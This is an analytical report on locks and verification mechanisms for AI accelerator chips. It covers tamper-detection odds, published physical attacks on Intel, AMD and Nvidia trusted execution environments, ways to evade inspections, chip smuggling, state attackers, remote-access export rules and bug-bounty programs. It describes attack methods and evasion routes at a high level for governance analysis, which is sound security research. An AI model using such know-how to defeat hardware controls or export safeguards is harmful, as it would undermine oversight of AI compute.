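| Share of chips altered | Every check spots it | Half of checks spot it | One check in ten spots it |
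|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

Even a modest chance of discovery can deter tampering. Suppose an owner would gain $30 million from tampering and would lose future deliveries worth $300 million if an inspector found out. Tampering would lose him money on average if the chance of discovery exceeded 10 percent, so the 14 percent in the table would be enough to deter him. An owner who can't buy chips legally has no future deliveries to lose, so none of the percentages in the table would deter him.

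The figures for spotting tampering are assumptions because nobody has good measurements. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how well tamper detection works on circuit boards against realistic attacks, and no comprehensive study of how much normal variation between boards or in their surroundings reduces its accuracy. Researchers usually report which test cases their method caught, and most choose those cases themselves. Tampering inside a chip involves far smaller features, so an inspector who can check only the board would probably miss it.

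The formula also assumes that each miss happens by chance. A more worrying possibility is that the inspectors' equipment always finds some kinds of tampering and never finds others. If there is an even chance that the owner chose an undetectable kind, a visit succeeds only about 48 percent of the time instead of 78 percent. More visits don't help much, because the chance of finding the tampering can never rise above 50 percent. If misses were independent, four visits would find something 99.8 percent of the time.

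If a check wrongly flags one clean chip in 200, then 300 checks at a site with no tampering will produce at least one false alarm about 78 percent of the time. A single alarm therefore can't count as proof, and inspectors would need a slower, more reliable test to confirm it. Ansari describes a proposed framework for auditing AI developers whose strictest level includes short-notice visits and the destruction of hardware samples for testing. Its proposers say this level is not yet feasible. Destroying all 300 chips in a sample would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, so an inspector would probably reserve that test for the few that looked suspicious.

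Several people could defeat the inspection without fooling the test itself. Before an expected visit, the owner could move altered chips off the site or undo a temporary change. Harrison and colleagues point out that an inspection checks for attacks at one moment and does not protect the system between visits. A bribed official could leave chips off the registry. Less obviously, the chip maker's staff could alter every unit at the factory. An inspector usually has to compare a suspect board with a trusted sample, and in that case the sample would match.

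Random sampling is good at catching an owner who unlocks thousands of chips for computing capacity, but it is much weaker against one who wants to forge attestations and may need the private key from only one chip. If one chip in 10,000 has been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it.

### Attacks on trusted servers

In 2025, two university teams demonstrated that danger in servers by publishing three attacks on trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD build these environments into processors (Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP) so that a company can run sensitive work on a machine in somebody else's data center. Each attack requires someone to fit a small device inside the server.

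| Attack | Products affected | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | $50 to $1,000 | Read or altered protected data on Intel, and planted back doors on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | $50 to $1,000 | Exposed attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Exposed attestation keys, and made unprotected AI work pass as protected |

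The cost range for Battering RAM and WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that hobbyists could carry out the third attack with secondhand equipment. Earlier research put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000.

The key that Chuang and colleagues extracted matters more than the low price of their attack. It came from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and it let them sign false attestations for any processor after physically attacking only one machine. A careful verifier could limit the damage by noticing that thousands of servers were using a single identity and rejecting it.

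Chuang and colleagues also got past Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which extends a trusted execution environment from the server's main processor to the AI chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's threat model, its list of the attacks a product should resist, builds on Intel's and AMD's. After breaking Intel's trusted execution environment, Chuang and colleagues ran work without protection on an AI chip and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They could also present an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own.

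They did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip, and the same approach would be harder on one. A server's main memory is on removable modules, while the H100's memory is inside the same sealed package as its processor, so an attacker would have to open the package. Nvidia treats that kind of attack as out of scope, so it makes no promise about it.

For governed chips, the result is most damaging to attestation of what a chip is doing, such as a claim that a training run stayed within agreed limits. It is less damaging to location verification, because a borrowed attestation would still identify the chip that signed it, and a registry would show that it was the wrong chip. It doesn't directly affect license checks, which don't need the chip to prove anything.

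The chip makers didn't dispute the findings. Intel, AMD and Arm, whose processor designs many companies license, said in response to Battering RAM that physical attacks are outside their products' threat models, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, for Battering RAM or WireTap. It recommended a stronger memory-protection mode on its newer server processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. After the third attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to the same position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

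The remaining defense is to control who can touch the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks are impossible without physical access, so machines in tightly guarded data centers resist them better. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from processors at known, physically secure sites, and Intel says that a server's owner can show which machines it controls. But the Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that rogue cloud employees, data-center technicians or law enforcement might carry out such an attack, or that someone might tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

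Keeping chips in a data center is a reasonable defense for cloud customers, because the cloud company wants to keep their business and so has reason to guard the machines. But when the owner of a governed chip is the attacker, the data center's guards work for the attacker. A regulator who knows which building a server is in then learns only who could have tampered with it. Data centers would help if a neutral party held the chips or if inspectors were permanently on site.

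### Protection that few buyers wanted

Proponents can answer that these products failed against an attack that nobody had paid their makers to stop. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum run by the Ethereum technology developer Flashbots, blames "a historic lack of demand for high security TEEs" rather than a limit of the technology. An older version of Intel's SGX checked that nobody had altered or replayed the contents of protected memory, but Intel removed the check because it slowed the processor down. The post says that manufacturers have also ignored well-known defenses against another famous family of attacks, because customers won't accept more than a few percent in lost performance or added cost for security.

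The post comes from someone who is trying to build more secure trusted hardware and so has an interest in saying that it can be done. But Chuang and colleagues, who broke the products, agree that the current memory encryption on servers is a step back from Intel's earlier version for personal computers, made to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. They also say that combining strong protection with that much memory requires further research, so restoring the old feature would not be enough.

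According to the post, the most rigorous hardware security research has gone into bank cards, SIM cards and cryptocurrency wallets, which are small, cheap and simple. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* agrees that much of the research has been on such devices, but is more cautious about applying it to AI chips. It says that adapting the defenses to these large, hot, fast chips may take substantial work. The broken servers are therefore better evidence against using today's commercial features for governance than against using a chip designed for the purpose.

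A cloud customer might pay extra to protect his data from the cloud company, but no buyer will pay extra for protection against himself. If stronger protection made a 10,000-chip cluster 5 percent slower, its owner would lose the equivalent of 500 chips, or $15 million at $30,000 each, and get nothing in return. A government would therefore have to require the protection or reward it, as CNAS proposes to do with easier export terms.

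### Chips that never reach the data center

Custody and inspection depend on the chips being where the records place them. Smuggling cases suggest that many may not be. Transformer reports that a Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough for three clusters of 10,000. The New York Times found vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips on their way to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

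In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," but by October 2026 the company said only that diversion was insignificant. The smuggling reports are accusations and journalists' estimates, and seizures and leaked records can't show how many shipments went unnoticed.

According to Transformer, investigations have concluded that smuggling typically happens in transit, on established trade routes. Most of the evidence therefore concerns chips that went missing on the way to the buyer's declared site, and much less of it concerns chips removed from a working data center. Seals and tamper checks would have caught none of the diverted shipments, because an inspector would have found no chips at the site.

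Missing chips are easier to detect than tampered ones. If 1 percent of a company's chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 300 chosen at random from the registry, the chance of finding at least one missing is 95 percent, assuming the equipment is reliable. The owner could show a different chip with a forged label, so each chip would have to prove its identity through attestation. Counting chips this way is probably the most useful safeguard against diversion that keeping them in data centers offers, and it requires no lock on the chip.

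The weakness of on-site inspections is timing. Suppose a shell company keeps its chips for 30 days, then ships them to China and disappears. An inspector who visits on a random day in the first year has about an 8 percent chance of finding the chips still there. Otherwise he learns that they are gone, which helps him block the next order from the same people if he can work out who they are. Visits soon after delivery, which Nvidia has promised along with its Fleet Intelligence tool, would improve the odds. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the export rules, has very limited resources for such visits, according to Transformer. If the company has dissolved by the time an inspector arrives, there may be nobody left to punish, and whoever now has the chips will not have to let him inspect them.

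## What changes when the attacker is a state that can make chips?

A government can turn an inspector away more easily than a company can, and it may also have chip factories, spies and many years to work on the problem. It can attack a chip's lock in ways that console hackers never could. But a state with chip factories has less need to attack the lock, because it can make its own chips, rent foreign ones, or keep using older chips that have no lock.

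### From hobbyists to governments

Petrie plans for two attackers in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The main one is the secret private project with $1 billion to spend, and the harder one is a state that has the chips and works on them openly. Neither has much in common with the people who broke consumer locks:

| | Pirates and hobbyists | Covert private project | State working openly |
|---|---|---|---|
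| Money | Thousands of dollars and a lot of free time | About $1 billion | Billions, if the goal matters enough |
| Patience | Until they lose interest | Until the money runs out or somebody talks | As long as the chips are useful |
| Tools | A home workshop | Commercial laboratory equipment | Chip factories and their laboratories |
| Legal exposure | Lawsuits and prison | Prosecution, if the police find it | None at home |
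| Goal | Free games, control of a device, reputation | 10,000 or more working chips | Computing power for a whole country |

Legal risk constrains a covert project more than it constrains a state. Gary Bowser, who helped sell devices for running pirated games on Nintendo consoles, received a 40-month prison sentence in the United States in 2022. A covert project has to hide from the police or find a country that tolerates it. It can't advertise for engineers, and any engineer it hires might talk. A state can recruit openly and protect its engineers from prosecution as long as they stay in the country.

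Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. The lowest is a company that wants to avoid license fees or reporting duties. The company would mostly attack software, by altering firmware or disguising its work to fool a monitoring system, and Ansari thinks existing protections could in principle stop it. The middle tier is a well-funded private group in a permissive country, which can use equipment sold on the open market to deduce secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. The top tier is a state with laboratories that can take chips apart and edit their circuits.

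Ansari expects the private group to attack selected chips rather than unlock them on an industrial scale, while Petrie designs against such a group unlocking 10,000 or more. If Ansari is right, Petrie's covert project is a smaller danger than he assumes, and the state is the attacker to worry about. The covert project's $1 billion is a modest sum for a state. Huawei, the company at the center of China's effort to make its own AI chips, spends about $25 billion a year on research and development, according to Báo Mới's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* (2026), so the project would cost about 4 percent of that annual budget.

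This difference in resources supports Rohlf's view that the iPhone is a poor guide to how much an adversary would spend to break a chip's lock. He would also assume that the adversary will find and use any flaw that exists. Prices for phone flaws give some idea of the gap. In 2024 Crowdfense, which buys software flaws and resells them to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 unlocked AI chips would be worth $300 million, more than 40 times as much.

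Rohlf's argument is persuasive about money but less so about who attacks iPhones, because governments have been paying for ways into them for years. But those governments had a different goal. Someone who breaks into a suspect's phone has to preserve the data on that phone, while the owner of 10,000 AI chips can ruin a thousand of them and still have most of what he wanted.

### What a state adds

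A state can afford to destroy chips for study. A thousand chips cost $30 million, or 3 percent of the covert project's budget. The covert project would also have to buy them without attracting attention, whereas a state can take them from companies on its territory.

A state can also steal what it would otherwise have to reverse-engineer. Rohlf expects states to steal source code and to target the devices of the engineers who write it. He adds that obscuring the firmware on the chip won't protect it from an attacker who can extract and analyze it. Design files would be even more useful, since they would show which circuits guard which parts of the chip. One defense is to make the design public. Petrie and colleagues want everything in their flexHEG proposal to be open source, which would leave only the keys worth stealing.

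They also want chips to stop working unless their owners install new firmware at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. This removes flaws the maker has learned about. It does much less against a state, which has every reason to keep a flaw secret while it remains useful.

The signing key would be the best thing to steal, because the cost of stealing it does not depend on the number of chips. If each attempt costs $200 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, a state would spend $800 million on average to get the key. That is $80,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but $800 per chip for a million.

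Splitting control among several keyholders helps less against a state than one might expect. Suppose that any two of three keys can sign a license and that the state has a one-in-four chance of stealing each. Its chance of getting at least two is:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16 percent

That is not much lower than 25 percent, although the state has to run three operations. If the state has a one in ten chance of stealing each key, its chance of getting two falls below 3 percent, so shared control works best when each key is hard to steal. The calculation also assumes that the thefts are independent, which may not hold. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in certified hardware security modules, which are hardened storage devices, but three keyholders who bought the same model would share its flaws.

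A recruited insider at the authorizer may not need to steal anything, because they could approve applications from shell companies, whose chips would then run on genuine licenses. Officials also worry about people close to the chip trade. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US policymakers are examining whether a business associate of Nvidia's former chief executive is a Chinese government asset. Reports say that she helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals for the company Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These allegations are unproven, and they concern sales, not designs or keys.

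Of the state threats, Ansari takes supply-chain tampering most seriously. How a defender could find it depends on when it happens. If someone alters the chip at the factory, it no longer matches its design, so photographs of sampled chips can reveal the change. Altering the design files leaves no such mismatch, so only an audit of the design can find the problem. Petrie calls for both checks. The state would also have to act early, because the designers finish their work long before anyone can smuggle a chip.

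Unlike any pirate, a state may also want to use the lock against its rival. Petrie lists this among the things his design must prevent. An attacker who made the security blocks reject valid licenses could stop honest customers' chips, including those in American data centers if they also had the blocks. Export controls alone don't require putting American data centers at risk, since a government could put the mechanism only on chips for sale abroad.

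### What a chip factory is good for

Chip factories run laboratories that find out why their chips fail. Engineers remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph the circuits with electron microscopes, and trace how they connect. They also use focused ion beams to cut or join individual wires, which lets them test a correction on a few chips before they pay for new production tooling. A state with such laboratories already has people who know how to trace the circuits of a finished chip and, to a lesser extent, how to change them.

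Reading a chip's circuitry is much easier than changing it because the chip doesn't have to survive. An engineer can ruin 50 chips while mapping a security block and still end up with a map that applies to every chip of that design. Changes have to leave each chip working, so the difficulty recurs with every unit.

Smaller features make a chip harder to edit. AI accelerators use manufacturing processes below 7 nanometers, though process names are partly marketing and the actual wires are wider than the names imply. Petrie cites a study on the limits of common ion-beam machines at the 14-nanometer process, so these machines were already reaching their limits on chips much coarser than today's. But less common machines have finer beams, and a state could buy or build them.

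Spreading the checks over the chip multiplies the number of edits an attacker must make. Petrie would also give each block duplicate counters, so that a single edit would not free it, and place some blocks in hard-to-reach parts such as the logic layers inside the stacked memory. An attacker with a map of the design could still find all of these, so the protection relies entirely on the time and risk of making thousands of precise changes to each chip.

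A factory can't shorten that work by putting the chips back on its production line. It processes whole wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips, and it can't add or remove circuits after it has cut out and packaged a chip. To remove the lock in bulk, a state would have to copy the design without the security blocks and make the copy, which takes a manufacturing process about as good as the original. A state with such a process would have little need for smuggled chips.

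According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Huawei executive acknowledged that China's chip makers have no access to EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns, and rely on an older generation of machines. Their engineers have practiced mostly on coarser circuits, where an ion beam has more room for error, so their experience only partly carries over to the newest chips. But a country may be able to analyze a chip it can't make, because photographing and editing chips requires different machines from printing them.

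Recent Chinese progress is hard to interpret for the same reason. Huawei has begun mass production of the Kirin 9050, a phone processor that fits in more transistors by folding its circuits into vertical layers. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the company's claim of a 53.5 percent gain in density. This is evidence of manufacturing skill, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone in China can cut a security block out of an Nvidia chip without wrecking the chip.

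### Ways around the lock

China now makes a lot of its own AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 of its Ascend AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by Báo Mới. That gave it 28 percent of the Chinese market, against 34 percent for Nvidia, which shipped 678,000. These shares imply a total of about two million chips, so more than a third came from other makers.

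Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says the company estimates that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. IDC's count for the first half of the year doesn't support him, though he may have meant later months. IDC's Nvidia figure is puzzling, because Nvidia said in August that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard. IDC may have counted chips that reached China through resellers or other countries.

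Chip counts exaggerate China's progress because, as Xu admits, an Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. If three Ascend chips do the work of one top Nvidia chip, Huawei's output for the half-year would equal about 190,000 top Nvidia chips. That would be enough for a training cluster of 100,000, but China's companies and government agencies all want a share, and Xu says that Huawei can't meet demand even at home. Peddie (2026) reports the same shortage in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, even though Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months.

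Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centers abroad. The October 2023 export rules barred sales of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China but left unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Demand then rose in Southeast Asia, where data centers bought the chips and served Chinese customers remotely, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

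Renting chips gets around the lock without an attack. A chip in Malaysia passes location verification because it really is in Malaysia, and it gets valid operating licenses because its owner is a legitimate company. Neither mechanism reveals who is using the chip over the internet. The guarantee processor might, if its rules covered the customer's work, but it doesn't exist yet.

The US government has tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license when a party knows that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). About 750 Nvidia H100 chips together reach that limit, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS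 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies across data centers that share computing resources or workloads, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one training run over several linked sites. It might still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites to serve finished models.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Data centers that serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Using remote access to train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them also requires a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, except sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according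 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

It is unclear how well the new rule will hold up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. It had also pushed for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That bill was still pending in early December. A data center that challenged the rule in court could cite both the earlier advice and the push for the bill. Enforcement also depends on data centers finding out who ultimately owns their customers, and owners could use shell companies to hide here too.

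The third way around the locks is to use older chips. Everything Nvidia has sold so far lacks a lock, and no later law can add one to chips in hostile hands. These chips should matter less over time, though. Petrie cites an estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia computing power doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip carried a lock from some date on, unlocked chips would make up half of the total computing power after ten months and about 6 percent after 40. A country that still relied on its old chips would then face rivals with 16 times as much computing power as before.

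The defender also has a timing problem. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development, and Ansari cites a further four years for the mechanisms to spread widely. If work started in January 2027, locked chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. That target is ambitious, and Huawei has an interest in announcing it. Ansari notes that assessments of China's position range from "generations behind" to near parity. But if Huawei comes close, locked chips will become common when China needs them least.

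### When the lock is the cheapest obstacle

Whether an adversary's best way to get computing power is to break the lock depends on what the other ways cost. The table compares the cost of each for one top chip's worth of computing over four years, including electricity. The costs of breaking a lock come from the earlier example with 10,000 chips and $50 million of research. The other assumptions are the prices and speeds listed in the table, power use of one kilowatt per chip, and an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

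| Route | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| New locked chip, class break | $35,000 per working chip | $39,000 |
| Older chips without a lock | Two at $20,000 each, half the speed | $47,000 |
| Domestic chips | Three at $15,000 each, a third of the speed | $56,000 |
| Renting abroad | $2 an hour, electricity included | $70,000 |
| New locked chip, per-chip attack | $68,750 per working chip | $72,000 |

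If a single flaw opens every chip, breaking the lock is the cheapest option from the start, and a state would do it even with plenty of domestic chips available. If each chip needs its own attack, the state would use every other route first, so a lock can deter a state that is able to break it.

Each price applies only until its route runs out of chips. Suppose a state wants the equivalent of a million top chips in a year. Its own factories supply 380,000, which is Huawei's half-year output doubled and divided by three. Older chips supply 100,000 and rental 200,000. That leaves it 320,000 short, so it will pay for per-chip attacks if it can get enough locked chips to attack. If the US remote-access rule closes the rental market, the shortfall grows to 520,000 and an attack on future locks becomes more attractive. If Huawei's output doubles instead, the shortfall disappears and an attack becomes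 less attractive.

Chips currently have no lock to break, so a smuggled new chip costs only its purchase price and electricity. Assuming a $30,000 chip, that is about $34,000 over four years, less than any route in the table. Singh relays a claim that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made on X: four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. This remains one person's claim. If he is right, and the companies used smuggled rather than rented chips, a lock would first raise the price of a route that Chinese developers already use.

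### Is costly, detectable cheating enough?

Ansari argues that the standard for these mechanisms should depend on the attacker. Against companies and private groups, they only have to make cheating cost more than compliance. Against a state, they don't have to resist completely, but they do have to make an attack leave evidence, which inspectors might find by cutting open sampled chips or noticing gaps in a registry.

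Evidence of tampering deters a state only if it has something to lose when others find out. A country that has signed an agreement to limit its AI training might lose the agreement, and its rivals would resume their own training. But a state that runs smuggled chips has already refused inspection and is already under the usual punishment, a ban on advanced chips. Evidence of tampering would add very little to what the US already believes about it.

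The cost half of Ansari's standard still works against an openly hostile state, as the table shows, because an attacker who doesn't mind discovery still has to pay for machines, engineers and ruined chips. That cost is enough for a lock that supplements an export ban. Petrie and colleagues go further and specify enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states", because they want guarantees that rival states could rely on even when punishment doesn't deter. Their stricter requirement is right for an agreement to prevent one dangerous training run, because a state that unlocked 10,000 chips at enormous expense might need them only once.

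A state that buys chips legally, unlike one that smuggles them, depends on a seller who can stop deliveries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. One of its conditions caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to US customers. If chips sold this way had locks, China could lose future supply over evidence of tampering.

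The strength of that threat depends on how much China wants to keep buying. According to ServerNews, Nvidia has begun shipping small batches of its H200 chip to China, but those sales brought in less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter. Chinese officials had already started steering companies toward domestic chips after Washington blocked a weaker Nvidia model in 2025. Xu concedes that the domestic chips are slower but says their supply is guaranteed.

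## Does it matter that hobbyists do not attack data-center chips?

Hobbyists who break a console's protections usually announce it, because recognition is much of their reward, whereas a state would keep quiet. Hardly any hobbyists work on data-center chips, so the makers face fewer attackers, but probably nobody will tell them when a lock has failed.

### Why consoles attract a crowd

A game console costs a few hundred dollars, so a hacker can ruin two or three without serious loss. If he succeeds, he gets something he can use at home, such as the freedom to run his own programs, and a conference talk can earn him a reputation. Hackers also build on one another's work. Iron Peak's attack on Apple's T2 chip, for example, combined two flaws that other people had found.

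At the assumed $30,000, an AI accelerator costs about a hundred times as much as a console, and many accelerators work only in specialized servers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State University, used a server with eight H100s, or $240,000 worth of chips. Few people have a use for such a machine at home.

Today's accelerators also have nothing to unlock. Owners do look for help in public when expensive hardware frustrates them. HotHardware's *$1,000 Bug Bounty Offered To Fix GeForce RTX 5090* reports that a small cloud company offered $1,000 for help with a fault that froze its Nvidia cards, including a workstation model that costs about $10,000. Other owners then reported the same problem.

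An operating license could attract the hobbyists that AI chips now lack. Companies resell old accelerators for a fraction of the original price, and those that no longer get licenses would sell for even less. Someone might buy a few for the pleasure of unlocking them. By then the lock would have served most of its purpose on those chips, but the same method might also unlock newer chips that share the design.

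For now, universities and corporate laboratories do most of the public research. Chuang and colleagues' attack on trusted servers is one example. The IBM and Ohio State team had a harder time because most of the firmware behind Nvidia's Confidential Computing is secret. They intercepted messages between the chip and its driver and compared them with Nvidia's patents. They still could not be sure which of two processors on the chip produces the attestation, because one was identified in a talk at Nvidia's conference and the other in the patents. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

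In 2026 a University of Toronto team won an award at a leading security conference for an attack on Nvidia graphics cards that can give an attacker control of the whole computer. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, an attacker who shares a machine with a victim can also steal the victim's cryptographic keys from the card's memory. Like most research of this kind, the work tests how well a chip protects its users from other people, and much less research tests how well a chip resists its own owner.

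### What a smuggler cannot download

Someone who wants to unlock an old iPhone can download a tool that other people wrote, but someone who buys a smuggled AI chip that is locked would have to develop an attack or find someone to sell him one.

The lack of a hobbyist community protects against small smugglers but hardly at all against a state. In the earlier example of a class break that takes $50 million of research, a buyer of 1,000 chips pays $80,000 per working chip. If hackers had published the method, he would pay only the $30,000 purchase price. A published method would save a state with a million chips only $50 per chip.

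### Five years of silence

Publishing an attack also warns the maker, as happened with the Xbox One's apps in 2024. A government that relied on a chip's lock would want the same warning so that it could stop sales and have the next design changed.

If no warning comes, there are two possible explanations. Either nobody has broken the lock, or somebody has and the news has not come out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, weighs one against the other:

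chance that the lock is broken, given silence = b × (1 − d) ÷ [b × (1 − d) + (1 − b)]

Here b is the chance, before considering the silence, that somebody has broken the lock. The chance that a break would have become public by now is d. Suppose that b is 50 percent after five years for both a console and an AI chip. Assume also that d is 90 percent for the console, because hobbyists like to publish, and 20 percent for the chip, because news of a state's success would come out only through a leak or a lucky discovery. Five years of silence then give:

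- for the console, (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 percent
- for the AI chip, (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent

The console's maker can be fairly confident that its lock still holds. The government has learned almost nothing. The gap remains with other starting beliefs:

| Belief that the lock is broken, before considering the silence | Console, after five silent years | AI chip, after five silent years |
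|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 76% |

Fewer people attack AI chips than consoles. That is a reason to start with a lower figure for the chip, but it also makes a later lack of reported breaks less informative. Even if the chip starts at 20 percent and the console at 50, the chip ends up at 17 percent and the console at 9.

An authorizer that issues operating licenses could also watch for a drop in requests, which might mean that owners have unlocked their chips and no longer need licenses. But scrapped chips would cause the same drop, and a careful owner would keep requesting licenses he didn't need.

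### Paying people to look

In 2024, CNAS proposed three substitutes for a hobbyist community. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run red teams, which are groups hired to attack a product before an enemy does, and offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. As a first step, CNAS suggested a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security features of current AI chips. There is no public sign that any government has set up any of the three.

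In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest in which more than 500 researchers could earn tens of thousands of dollars by attacking four experimental secure processors. *University of Michigan's MORPHEUS technology emerges unscathed from bug bounty effort* (RISC-V International, 2021) reports that no one broke one of the four, the University of Michigan's Morpheus. The contestants reached the processors over the internet, so the contest did not test physical attacks.

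*Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced private Nvidia bounties run by Intigriti, a company that connects businesses with freelance hackers. The scope of these bounties is not public and may include firmware. By November 2026 Nvidia also had a public bounty, which covers two software packages, pays at most $15,000 and excludes attacks that need physical access. A separate disclosure program accepts reports on any Nvidia product but pays nothing and also excludes such attacks. The public bounty and the disclosure program therefore do not reward research on the physical attacks open to a chip's owner.

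The rewards are also small. Nvidia's highest reward would cover half the price of a $30,000 chip that a researcher bought to attack, if the bounty applied to chips at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that rewards for even critical hardware flaws rarely exceed $100,000, while Crowdfense offered at least $5 million for a way into an iPhone.

Both programs forbid participants to discuss a flaw without Nvidia's consent. This is normal practice and gives the company time to fix the flaw, but a government relying on the lock might not hear about it. A bounty for governed chips would need to require that reports also go to the regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests routine audits against a standard for AI chips modeled on FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic equipment. Those audits would give a regulator the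 results.

Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* also offers $2 million to $10 million in private money for designs, prototypes and secure enclosures, and for red teams to attack them. Even if red teams got all $10 million, they would have a fifth of the $50 million assumed for the attacker's research.

There are also smaller public contests. Entrants in Texas A&M University's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* in July 2026 built AI systems to attack chip designs before manufacture. In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* in May 2026, some teams used language models to hide malicious circuits in small test designs, and others tried to find them. These contests train people, but they don't test the locks on the chips that smugglers would buy.

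If paid attackers find no flaw in a chip's lock, that is better evidence of its security than hobbyists publishing none, because the government knows that the paid attackers tried. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the lock has a flaw that a state could exploit. Outsiders who would publish the flaw have perhaps a 10 percent chance of finding it in five years, since so few are looking. If they publish nothing, the 50 percent falls only to 47. Now suppose that a red team working for a few months has a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw and always reports its result. If it finds nothing, the 50 percent falls to 29, and a second, independent team that also finds nothing lowers it to 14.

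### AI models as attackers

In 2026 AI models began to do much of the searching that once took a community of experts. Researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find a critical flaw in the Java programming language and write a working attack in three hours, for less than $200, according to The Standard's *AI unearths critical 'Java4Shell' flaw in hours*. OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and found 948 distinct flaws that would let an attacker gain greater control of a machine, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw.

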